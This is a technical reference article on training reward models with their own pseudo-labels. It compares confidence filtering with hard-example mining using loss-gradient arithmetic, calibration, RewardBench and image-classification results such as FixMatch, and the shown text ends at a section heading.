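# Confidence filtering versus hard-example mining when reward models label their own data

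## Reward models, their own labels and the choice among them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers to predict which ones people would prefer. Developers use it in place of human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers to a prompt or to filter training data.

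Reward models learn from human comparisons of answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. A language model can write as many new pairs of answers as needed at little cost. A developer who has run out of human labels can therefore have the reward model label new pairs, then train it further on those labels. Some of the labels will be wrong, so the developer has to choose which to use. Confidence filtering keeps only the labels on which the model is confident, while hard-example mining concentrates on the pairs on which it is uncertain.

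### From a preference pair to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two candidate answers. An annotator marks the better answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons instead of scores because an annotator may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still easily see which of two answers is better.

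The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is called the margin, and the logistic function turns it into a probability. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to whichever answer it prefers, so confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1. A pair with a small margin is called a close pair.

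Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.3. The margin is 1.2, and the probability that A wins is 0.77. The loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B, since the probability that B wins is only 0.23. If further training on the label "A" widens the margin to 2, the loss for that label falls to 0.13.

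Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. The label usually doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. Some annotators rate answers on a scale from 1 to 5, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers mostly reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Training then treats a pair rated 5 and 2 the same as a pair rated 4 and 3.

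Reward models come in several forms. A scalar model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer, so the developer compares two answers by scoring each and subtracting. A pairwise model takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that one is better. A generative model writes a critique before it gives its verdict.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself on preference pairs, with the same logistic loss. The score of an answer is

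β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer under the reference model)

where the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before DPO training, and β is a constant that the developer sets. (The full expression has another term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels in the subtraction.) With β at 0.1, suppose training has made answer A twenty times as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (log 20 + log 2), or 0.37, and the implied confidence is 0.59. A model trained with DPO can thus rank pairs by margin just as an ordinary reward model can.

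### The self-training loop

Self-training is the procedure of labelling data with a model and retraining the model on a selection of those labels. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, set it out for reward models in a form that can stand for the general case:

1. Train a reward model on the few pairs that people have labelled. This is the seed model.
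2. Run the model on a large pool of unlabelled pairs. For each pair, record the answer with the higher probability as the chosen one. This record is the pseudo-label.
3. Select some of the pseudo-labels. He and colleagues keep those with a confidence of at least 0.8.
4. Add the selected pairs to the human-labelled ones and train the model on the combined set.
5. Label the whole pool again with the new model, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

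The pseudo-label in step 2 is binary, so a pair where the model's confidence in A was 0.52 gets the same label, "A is better", as a pair where it was 0.97. Because step 5 starts again from the human labels, no pseudo-label is permanent. A pair that missed the threshold in one round can pass it in the next, and a label can flip. But a wrong label may also persist, because training on it tends to make the model more confident in it, an effect known as confirmation bias.

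In step 2, a person or a stronger model can supply outside labels for some or all of the pairs, in place of labels from the reward model in training. The selection in step 3 may still use the reward model's own margins.

### Which pairs each rule keeps

Take six unlabelled pairs, invented for the purpose, with the confidence that a seed model assigns to its preferred answer in each.

| Pair | The two answers | Confidence | Margin | Filter at 0.8 | Mining the least confident half |
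| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The right capital city; a wrong one | 0.97 | 3.48 | keeps | drops |
| 2 | A full reply; one that breaks off mid-sentence | 0.91 | 2.31 | keeps | drops |
| 3 | Working code; code that calls a missing function | 0.84 | 1.66 | keeps | drops |
| 4 | A sound proof; a proof with a mistake in the middle | 0.66 | 0.66 | drops | keeps |
| 5 | Two translations of one paragraph | 0.58 | 0.32 | drops | keeps |
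| 6 | A detailed explanation; a short one | 0.52 | 0.08 | drops | keeps |

Here the two rules split the pairs between them only because of where the cut-offs are set. A filter at 0.6 would also keep pair 4, so the model would train on it under either rule. Hard-example mining also doesn't have to drop any pairs, since a developer can keep all six and give the uncertain ones more weight.

Hard-example mining can also rank pairs by loss instead of uncertainty. When the model supplies its own labels, both methods give the same ranking, because the loss is −log(confidence), which is highest for the least confident pair and never exceeds 0.69. With outside labels, the rankings can differ. Suppose an annotator looks at pair 2 and marks the answer that the model rejected with 0.91 confidence. The loss on that pair is 2.41, while the loss on pair 6 is 0.65 or 0.73, depending on which answer the annotator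 picks. Mining by loss would then select pair 2 first, while mining by uncertainty would still pass over it.

### Three senses of "hard"

The word "hard" covers pairs that have little in common. Pairs 4, 5 and 6 can illustrate the difference.

Pair 4 is hard because the model has not yet learned it. One of the proofs contains a mistake that anybody who checks the algebra will find, and a model with more training on proofs would put a wide margin between the two.

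Pair 5 could become hard because of a wrong label. Suppose one translation is plainly better, but an annotator clicks on the other by accident. As long as the model favours the better translation, its loss on this pair stays high even though its preference is correct, and training to reduce the loss pushes the margin towards zero or past it.

Pair 6 is hard because people disagree about it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same example, a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. Further training cannot remove this disagreement. If half of all readers prefer each answer, the correct prediction is 0.5, so a confident prediction is a mistake. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the share of annotators who prefer each answer as the training target, so when six out of ten choose A, the model should output 0.6.

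In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (2022), a paper mostly about image classification, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues distinguished unlearned examples from unlearnable ones and warned that examples with a high loss may be mislabelled or ambiguous. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates those two cases. It treats disagreement from inattention or unclear instructions as noise to clean up, and disagreement from people's beliefs and experience as a signal worth recording.

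A low margin alone does not distinguish these cases, since it shows only that two scores are close. Having several annotators label each pair would reveal disagreement, and a careful second reading would catch a mistake. Mindermann and colleagues train a second model on data held out from the main training set and compare the two models' losses on each example. If the main model's loss is high and the second model's is low, the example is probably learnable. If both losses are high, the label may be wrong or the example may be ambiguous, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

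Real preference data contain many labeling mistakes and much honest disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels at 3.58% in HelpSteer and 47.77% in SHP, two public datasets, and notes that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Mistakes alone can hardly explain a share near one half, so much of the SHP figure is probably honest disagreement that the estimate counts as error.

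In self-training, a pair the model has not learned can easily get a wrong label too. If the seed model prefers the faulty proof in pair 4, its pseudo-label marks that proof as the better one.

### Calibration

Both selection rules rely on the model's confidence, so it matters whether the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the choices a calibrated model makes with 0.8 confidence, 80% are right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days.

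A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a reward model judges 600 pairs at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 81% of them right, and judges 400 pairs at 0.6 and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.09 and 0. The first bin holds 60% of the pairs, so the error is 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.054. This model is overconfident on its high-confidence pairs, which are the ones a confidence filter keeps.

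If the seed model in the table is calibrated, we can calculate the expected number of wrong labels from its confidences. This is 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.28 for pairs 1 to 3 and 0.34 + 0.42 + 0.48 = 1.24 for pairs 4 to 6. The filter therefore yields cleaner labels, but the pairs it drops contain most of the model's expected mistakes.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, though. A model that outputs 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the answers is random, but it is useless. Calibration is also an average, so a model can be calibrated overall but not on each kind of input. In an example from Thies and colleagues, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather, and it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The forecasts look calibrated when pooled but are wrong in both. A reward model could likewise be right on 90% of chat pairs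 and 70% of mathematics pairs at the same confidence of 0.8. A filter with a single threshold would then let through more wrong labels in mathematics than the model's overall calibration suggests.

### RewardBench

To find out whether a round of self-training has helped, researchers need pairs that have trustworthy labels and weren't used in the training. Many use *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a public test with 2,985 prompts in its four main categories, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. The reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the chosen answer higher. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

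The Chat category (358 prompts) tests a basic ability to recognise the better reply in open-ended conversation. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and answers that look good but respond to a subtly different instruction. Safety (740) covers refusals of both dangerous requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with versions that contain errors.

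Lambert and colleagues chose pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement. Older test sets came from ordinary preference data, and annotators disagreed so often that accuracy had a ceiling somewhere between 60 and 70%. Most pairs in Chat Hard are hard in the same way as pair 4, where careful checking can establish the answer. A gain on Chat Hard is therefore evidence that a model has learned to detect subtle faults, but it is little evidence of how the model handles pairs on which people disagree.

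*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor test, covers part of that gap. The model must pick the one correct answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The test also adds a category, Ties, of questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well on Ties by ranking every right answer above every wrong one while keeping the margins among the right answers small.

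## What a model's own label can teach

A confidence filter yields clean labels, but even a correct label teaches the model almost nothing if the model's prediction was already close to it. The calculation below is this reference's own and measures a label's effect by the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step.

### The push on one pair

Suppose a model labels a pair with the answer it prefers, and let p be its confidence in that answer. The loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the margin is −(1 − p). Training therefore widens the margin, with a gradient of size 0.45 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95. Because a pseudo-label always matches the preference of the model that assigned it, every update strengthens that preference.

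If the model is calibrated, the answer it prefers is really the better one with probability p. The push then goes towards the truth with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. On average, the push towards the truth is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)(1 − p) = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The model's own label produces a large update on a close pair, where the label is little better than chance, and almost no update on a pair the model is very confident about, where the label is nearly always right. The product of the update's size and the label's advantage over chance is greatest at p = 0.75.

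Now suppose the label comes from outside and is always correct. It matches the model's preference with probability p, which gives a push of 1 − p, and differs from it with probability 1 − p, which gives a push of p. Both pushes are towards the correct label, so the expected push is 2p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5.

| Confidence p | Size of push, own label | Expected push towards the truth, own label | Expected push towards the truth, correct outside label |
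| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.095 |

Uncertain pairs are thus the most useful ones to label from an outside source, though the model's own labels for them teach it nothing on average. Even at high confidence, the model's own label gives less than half the expected push of a correct outside label. This is because outside labels also correct the model's rare mistakes, and correcting a mistake made at 0.95 confidence produces a push of 0.95.

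Real annotators also make mistakes. If a labeller is right with probability q and the model's confidence is p, the expected push towards the truth is q − p² − (1 − p)². The model's own label is the case q = p, so an outside label is better exactly when its accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. An annotator who is right 80% of the time gives an expected push of 0.3 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95 the expected push is −0.105, so this annotator's labels would on average move the model away from the truth.

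By the same arithmetic, the pushes on the six invented pairs from the previous section add up to 1.52 when the model's own labels are used. A filter that keeps only the three pairs above 0.8 confidence keeps 18% of that total but 52% of the expected push towards the truth, so most of what it removes is noise, but it also loses about half of the useful signal.

### Soft labels

The pseudo-labels so far are hard labels, which record only the preferred answer. A soft label instead records a probability t for that answer. The loss is then −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), and the push on the margin is t − p. When the model uses its own probability p as the label, t equals p and the push is zero on every pair. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives the same result as a formal example, showing that a model already minimises the loss on its own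 soft labels, so training on them need not change it.

Their experiments only partly support this. In one, a network trained on upright handwritten digits labelled digits at gradually increasing angles and retrained at each stage. On digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, it reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. The gap was smaller on school portraits from different decades, which the network sorted by gender: 82.6% with hard labels and 80.1% with soft ones. Soft labels still did slightly better than no retraining. A likely reason is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network's predictions then differ a little from the labels it produced with every part switched on, so retraining still changes the network.

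Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that soft labels worked better than hard ones in image classification. They used the model's predictions from the previous pass through the data as labels and added a penalty that concentrates each prediction on one class, so the gradient was not zero there either.

### Why one pair at a time is not enough

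The calculation assumes that the model is calibrated. If its confidence is 0.9 but it is right only 70% of the time, the expected push towards the truth is 0.04 instead of 0.08. It also assumes that one answer in each pair is better, which fails for pairs on which readers split evenly.

Even when both assumptions hold, a positive expected push doesn't make the model more accurate on the pair itself. A calibrated model that labels 100 pairs with a confidence of 0.75 gets 75 of them right. If each pair responds only to its own push, training on these labels can't flip any of the model's preferences. If training raises its confidence to 0.85, its accuracy stays at 75% and it becomes overconfident.

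Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from how training on one pair affects others, which the calculation ignores. The model uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on one also changes the margins of similar pairs and can correct a wrong preference among them. Most theory of self-training is about when this happens.

### Boundaries in sparse regions

One line of theory starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for a prediction of 0.5 and zero for a prediction of 0 or 1. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained a classifier on labelled examples and penalized the entropy of its predictions for unlabelled ones. They treat self-training as a special case of this method.

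The entropy penalty resembles the loss on soft labels, except that the label changes with the prediction, so the gradient is not always zero. For a margin m, the gradient's size is m × p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.22 near p = 0.82 and then shrinks. Entropy minimisation therefore works like a gradual confidence filter, whereas hard labels without a filter produce the largest gradients on the most uncertain pairs.

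To lower the total entropy, the classifier has to move its decision boundary, the set of inputs for which it considers both classes equally likely, away from crowded regions and into sparse ones. This helps if the true boundary also runs through a sparse region. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) illustrates the idea with handwritten zeros and ones. A digit on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

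Grandvalet and Bengio tested the entropy penalty on two artificial clusters in 50 dimensions, one per class. The average error over 75 set-ups was 14.9% with the labelled examples alone, 14.1% with the entropy penalty and 10.4% with true labels for every example. The unlabelled examples helped most when the clusters hardly overlapped. In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, and the unlabelled examples helped very little. The penalty avoided harm there only because its weight, chosen by checking against labelled data, was close to zero.

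### Whether preference pairs leave a gap

For preference pairs, the boundary consists of pairs whose two answers are equally good. There is a simple reason to expect that region to be crowded. Suppose a language model writes both answers to a prompt independently, and each answer has a true quality score drawn from a distribution with density f. The density of pairs whose scores differ by t is

∫ f(s) f(s + t) ds

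By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is never larger than its value at t = 0. So for any distribution of quality, the most common difference in quality between two answers from the same source is zero, and the true boundary runs through the densest region. Consistent with this, the seed model of He and colleagues gave most pairs a confidence near 0.5, though that may be partly because the model had learned little.

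The differences can sometimes cluster away from zero, for example when one answer comes from a much stronger language model than the other. Answers in mathematics and code are often either right or wrong, so a pair with one right and one wrong answer lies far from the boundary, and a pair with two right or two wrong answers lies on it. Removing the pairs on the boundary would leave a gap around it. The assumption that few pairs lie near the boundary is therefore more plausible for checkable tasks than for open conversation.

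In *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, Oymak and Gulcu (2020) analyzed a linear classifier that labels unlimited data and retrains on those labels with a squared-error loss. In one theorem, the data follow a bell curve along the direction that separates the classes, with its peak on the true boundary. The retrained classifier then makes exactly the same predictions as before, whatever the threshold for rejecting low-margin points. When there is a gap between the classes, retraining can improve the classifier greatly, even without rejection. So a confidence filter can't make up for a missing gap, at least in this simple setting.

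Regularisation, which means keeping a model simple by measures such as penalising large weights or stopping training early, can help a model learn from its own labels. In the bell-curve case, Oymak and Gulcu prove that either measure turns the classifier towards the direction in which the data vary most, which in their set-up is also the direction that separates the classes. If signal and noise are equally strong and the classifier starts 60 degrees away from the ideal direction, then by their formula it is 41 degrees away after one training step. Accuracy rises from 65% to 71%, where the best possible is 75%. In preference data, the direction of greatest variation might instead be answer length, and the same step would then turn the model towards length.

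They also studied two overlapping clusters, with 20 labelled examples in 400 dimensions. Rejecting low-margin points gave better accuracy than keeping everything, especially when unlabelled data were scarce, though keeping everything also improved the classifier once the pool was large enough. Three rounds of self-training on fresh data could do noticeably better than 20 rounds on the same data, which reinforced the classifier's mistakes. This favours generating new pairs for each round.

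### Correction by neighbours

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) present a different theory, which doesn't rely on confidence, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two examples neighbours if small changes can turn both into the same input. For a preference pair, a small change might be a rewording of one answer. Their expansion assumption is that any small set of examples in a class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set. They also assume that small changes rarely move an example across the true boundary, and write μ for the share of examples where this can happen.

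Training then combines the pseudo-labels with a penalty for treating neighbours differently. Suppose 10 wrongly labelled examples have 40 correctly labelled neighbours. To satisfy the penalty, the model must give all 50 the same class. Giving them the wrong class contradicts 40 pseudo-labels, while giving them the right one contradicts only 10. The model that fits the pseudo-labels best therefore corrects the mistakes. If pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class and c is above 3, the error of the new model is at most

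2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With c = 5 and μ = 0, pseudo-labels with 10% errors yield a model with at most 5% errors.

Close preference pairs are a problem here too. If small rewordings could reverse the true preference in 10% of pairs, the bound would exceed 20% even for perfect pseudo-labels, so it would guarantee little. Wei and colleagues' evidence for expansion comes from images, and He and colleagues' loop does not penalise treating neighbours differently.

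The 2024 paper *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, about models that outperform the weaker ones that label their data, extends the idea to examples with no label. It shows that a model can do well on these examples if they have many correctly labelled neighbours. This matters for confidence filtering, which leaves the pairs it drops unlabelled. A model could learn to spot a subtle mistake in a proof without a label for that pair if the confident pairs include enough similar proofs with plainer mistakes.

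*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes the gain to "overlap" points, which contain both a pattern the labelling model can recognize and one it can't. Suppose the better of two answers is complete and has the sounder proof. A model that judges only by completeness labels the pair correctly, and training on that label can teach it something about proofs.

In self-training, the new model usually has the same capacity as the one that labelled the data, so greater capacity can't explain an improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists heavier regularisation and early stopping as the other explanations in earlier work. It also analyses a regime where the new model improves only if the number of pseudo-labels is within a bounded range, so more data can hurt. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025)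 analysed a small network trained on a simpler network's labels and found that, with abundant data, it corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

### Training on every pseudo-label

He and colleagues justify their confidence filter by stating that training on all pseudo-labels would produce a model with "identical performance", citing the book by Chapelle and colleagues. The book's claim covers only classifiers that minimise the number of mistakes on the training data. Such a classifier makes no mistakes on its own labels, so training on them leaves nothing to correct. Chapelle and colleagues add that a method that maximises margins does move the boundary, away from the unlabelled points.

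A reward model minimises the logistic loss, whose gradient on each pair has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to its own label. This is never zero, so training always changes the model's parameters, but it may not change its preferences. For example, multiplying every score by ten widens every margin and lowers the loss without changing any preference. Kumar and colleagues use this argument to show that self-training needs regularisation, as do Oymak and Gulcu. When Kumar and colleagues removed dropout and another regulariser in their experiment with rotated digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8%.

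None of this is specific to uncertain pairs. A model's pseudo-labels match its own predictions whether it is confident or not, so if that match made training pointless, training on a filtered set would be pointless too. Wei and colleagues prove an improvement from training on every pseudo-label, and Arazo and colleagues trained successfully without a confidence threshold. The claim by He and colleagues is therefore wrong as a general statement. A better reason to filter is that it removes large updates in nearly random directions.

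Training a model on its own labels can also make it worse. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which one round of this training doubles a classifier's loss, even though the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

### Scattered and systematic mistakes

Other pairs can correct a wrong label or reinforce it, depending on which pairs are mislabeled. Suppose a calibrated model labels 1,000 pairs at a confidence of 0.9, so that 100 labels are wrong and each label pushes the model by 0.1. The shorter answer is better in 150 pairs, and the longer one is better in the other 850. The mistakes could be spread evenly across all the pairs, or they could all be among the 150.

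| | Wrong labels where the shorter answer is better (150 pairs) | Net push towards the truth | Wrong labels where the longer answer is better (850 pairs) | Net push towards the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered mistakes | 15 | +12 | 85 | +68 |
| Systematic mistakes | 100 | −5 | 0 | +85 |

The total is +80 in both cases, and overall accuracy and calibration are also the same. But with scattered mistakes, nine in ten labels are right among the pairs where the shorter answer is better, and those labels can outweigh the wrong ones. With systematic mistakes, two thirds of the labels in that group are wrong, so training teaches the model to prefer the longer answer there. Correction by neighbours also fails if the 100 mistakes have neighbours only within their group of 150, because the neighbourhood is then at most 1.5 times as large as the set of mistakes, and the theorem requires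 a factor of 3.

A confidence filter at 0.8 keeps all 1,000 pairs in either case. Labelling more pairs with the same model tends to average out scattered mistakes, but it doesn't help against a systematic mistake either, because the new labels repeat it.

Self-training can sometimes remove a bias of this kind. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied a linear classifier that relied partly on a spurious feature, which was correlated with the correct label in the labelled data but unrelated to it in the unlabelled data. They proved that self-training drives the weight on that feature to zero if the classes are well separated and the classifier starts out fairly accurate and relies on the feature only a little. They confirmed the effect in neural networks on altered images of digits and faces, but did not test reward models.

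They also describe how the process can fail. If the classifier already gets most examples right with very high confidence, those examples have almost no effect on training, and a small uncertain group determines its direction. If the useful features don't help classify that group, the classifier can lower its loss only by relying more on the spurious feature. For a reward model biased towards length, the favourable case would be a pool in which length and quality are unrelated and the pairs cover every level of confidence. A developer can balance the lengths without any labels, but checking that length and quality are unrelated requires an outside judgement of quality.

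## Image classifiers trained on their own labels

Researchers developed confidence filtering mostly on image classification, where they can check every pseudo-label. They take a data set that people have fully labelled, hide most of the labels, let the model fill them in and compare its labels with the hidden ones. Learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones is called semi-supervised learning, and the most common test of it is CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes.

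### From self-training to a threshold

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) traces self-training to papers from 1965 and 1975. By 2005 researchers were using it with a confidence threshold to train object detectors, and in 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee applied it to deep neural networks under the name pseudo-labelling. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) described pseudo-labelling as simple and widely used, but its results suggested that it could not compete with newer methods on its own.

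The main rival was consistency regularisation, which trains a network to give the same prediction for differently altered copies of one image. FixMatch combined the two approaches in 2020, and later papers kept its design but changed the rule for setting the confidence threshold. Recent papers still refer to it. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), which studies data where a few classes supply most of the examples, describes the thresholds of FixMatch and two successors, FlexMatch and FreeMatch.

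### Measuring confirmation bias

Arazo and colleagues first tested pseudo-labelling with few safeguards. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten passes, then added the other images with the soft labels described in the previous section. The network came to fit its own labels closely, including the wrong ones. With 500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, its error on held-out images was 52.44%, compared with 43.64% for a network trained on the labelled images alone. The pseudo-labels probably did harm, though the comparison is rough because the second network also had dropout and more varied image alterations. With 4,000 labelled images, the pseudo-labels helped, reducing the error from 19.26% to 11.40%.

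To measure confirmation bias, Arazo and colleagues looked only at the images that the network currently got wrong and calculated how certain it was about them. With C classes and a predicted probability p_c for each class c, the measure is

r = average over wrong predictions of −(1/C) × Σ log p_c

The measure r is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes, and it rises as the network becomes more certain. With two classes, a wrong prediction made at 0.5 confidence contributes 0.69, one at 0.9 contributes 1.20 and one at 0.99 contributes 2.31. Confirmation bias made r rise steeply during training. Because r doesn't reflect how many predictions are wrong, it is informative only alongside the error rate. It also requires the true labels, which a developer with a pool of unlabelled preference pairs doesn't have.

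Arazo and colleagues then added two remedies. The first was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% ship gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 ship", so the network is no longer trained towards complete certainty. The second was a minimum number of labelled images in each batch, the group of examples processed in one training step. With 500 labelled images among 50,000 and batches of 100, a batch contains on average only one label that is sure to be right. They raised this to 16 by repeating the labelled images. The table gives the error on held-out images, in per cent.

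| | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither remedy | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

The minimum number of labelled images per batch matters most when labels are scarce. With 4,000 labels, an average batch already has about eight labelled images, and raising that to 16 changes little on CIFAR-10. Too many labelled images per batch can increase the error, which went back up to 19.40% with 64 per batch and 500 labels in total.

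How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. With 500 labels, a second architecture still had an error of 29.50% when both remedies were used. Adding mild dropout and random colour changes reduced the error to 10.94%, but stronger dropout without the colour changes gave 30.56%. None of these experiments used a confidence threshold, so filtering is not the only way to limit confirmation bias.

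### FixMatch

FixMatch handles each unlabelled image as follows:

1. Make a weakly altered copy, shifted by up to an eighth of its width or height and, half of the time, flipped left to right.
2. Run the network on this copy. If the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.95, use that class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image for now.
3. Make a strongly altered copy of the same image, with random distortions such as inverted colours or changed contrast and with a patch blanked out.
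4. Train the network to predict the pseudo-label from the strongly altered copy.

Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. The network produces new pseudo-labels at every step, while the loop of He and colleagues works in separate rounds. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues report an average error of 5.07%. Training on the labelled images alone, with the same strong alterations, gave an error of about 40%.

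When a model is confident, training on its own label produces almost no update, as the previous section showed. Strongly altering the image before training avoids this problem. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on a weakly altered copy of an image and only 0.60 on a strongly altered copy. Training on the weak copy would produce a push of 0.03, while training on the strong copy produces a push of 0.40. The label is "cat" in both cases. If the classifier is calibrated, that label is right 97% of the time, so the expected push towards the truth rises from 0.028 to 0.376. FixMatch thus combines the two strategies compared in this reference by filtering for confident labels, then making the examples harder before training on them.

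The experiments suggest that FixMatch's accuracy depends mostly on training with strongly altered images. When Sohn and colleagues changed only the strong alteration, replacing it with a weak one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% of random guessing. When they used strong alteration for the labelling step as well, training diverged early. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with 250 labels, ordinary pseudo-labelling with the same 0.95 threshold had an error of 46.49%, compared with 4.86% for FixMatch. FixMatch also used seven times as many unlabelled images per step, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

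Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold, using one set of 250 labelled images. The last three columns are percentages, and the last two give values from the end of training.

| Threshold | Test error | Wrong labels among those kept | Unlabelled images kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 6.39 | 100.00 |
| 0.50 | 5.87 | 5.40 | 100.00 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 5.35 | 99.82 |
| 0.90 | 4.90 | 3.85 | 99.21 |
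| 0.95 | 4.84 | 3.47 | 98.13 |
| 0.97 | 5.00 | 2.30 | 96.35 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 2.06 | 92.14 |

They conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The table supports this only weakly, because CIFAR-10 is easy enough that even a threshold of 0.99 keeps 92% of the images by the end of training. Results for thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 also differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point, less than the variation between different sets of 250 labelled images. The safest reading is that, on this data set, a threshold well above 0.5 helps by one or two percentage points and its exact value hardly matters.

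### What a fixed threshold costs

FixMatch's 95% confidence threshold excludes more usable images early in training and on harder data. A new network is rarely that confident, so most of the unlabelled images go unused. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy problem of two interlocking crescents of points, only four of them labelled. FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels.

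The loss is also uneven across classes. A network becomes confident about easy classes first, so it gets more pseudo-labels for them and becomes more confident still, while the hard classes get few or none. In a run on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an accuracy of 56.35% after 200,000 of about a million training steps, and Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned half of the classes poorly. Their method, which sets a separate threshold for each class, had reached 94.29% by then, above FixMatch's final accuracy.

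*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derives two effects of a fixed confidence threshold, assuming two equally common classes that each follow a bell curve. The threshold drops more examples when the classes are closer together, and it keeps unequal numbers from the two when one varies more than the other.

### Moving thresholds, weights and a second test

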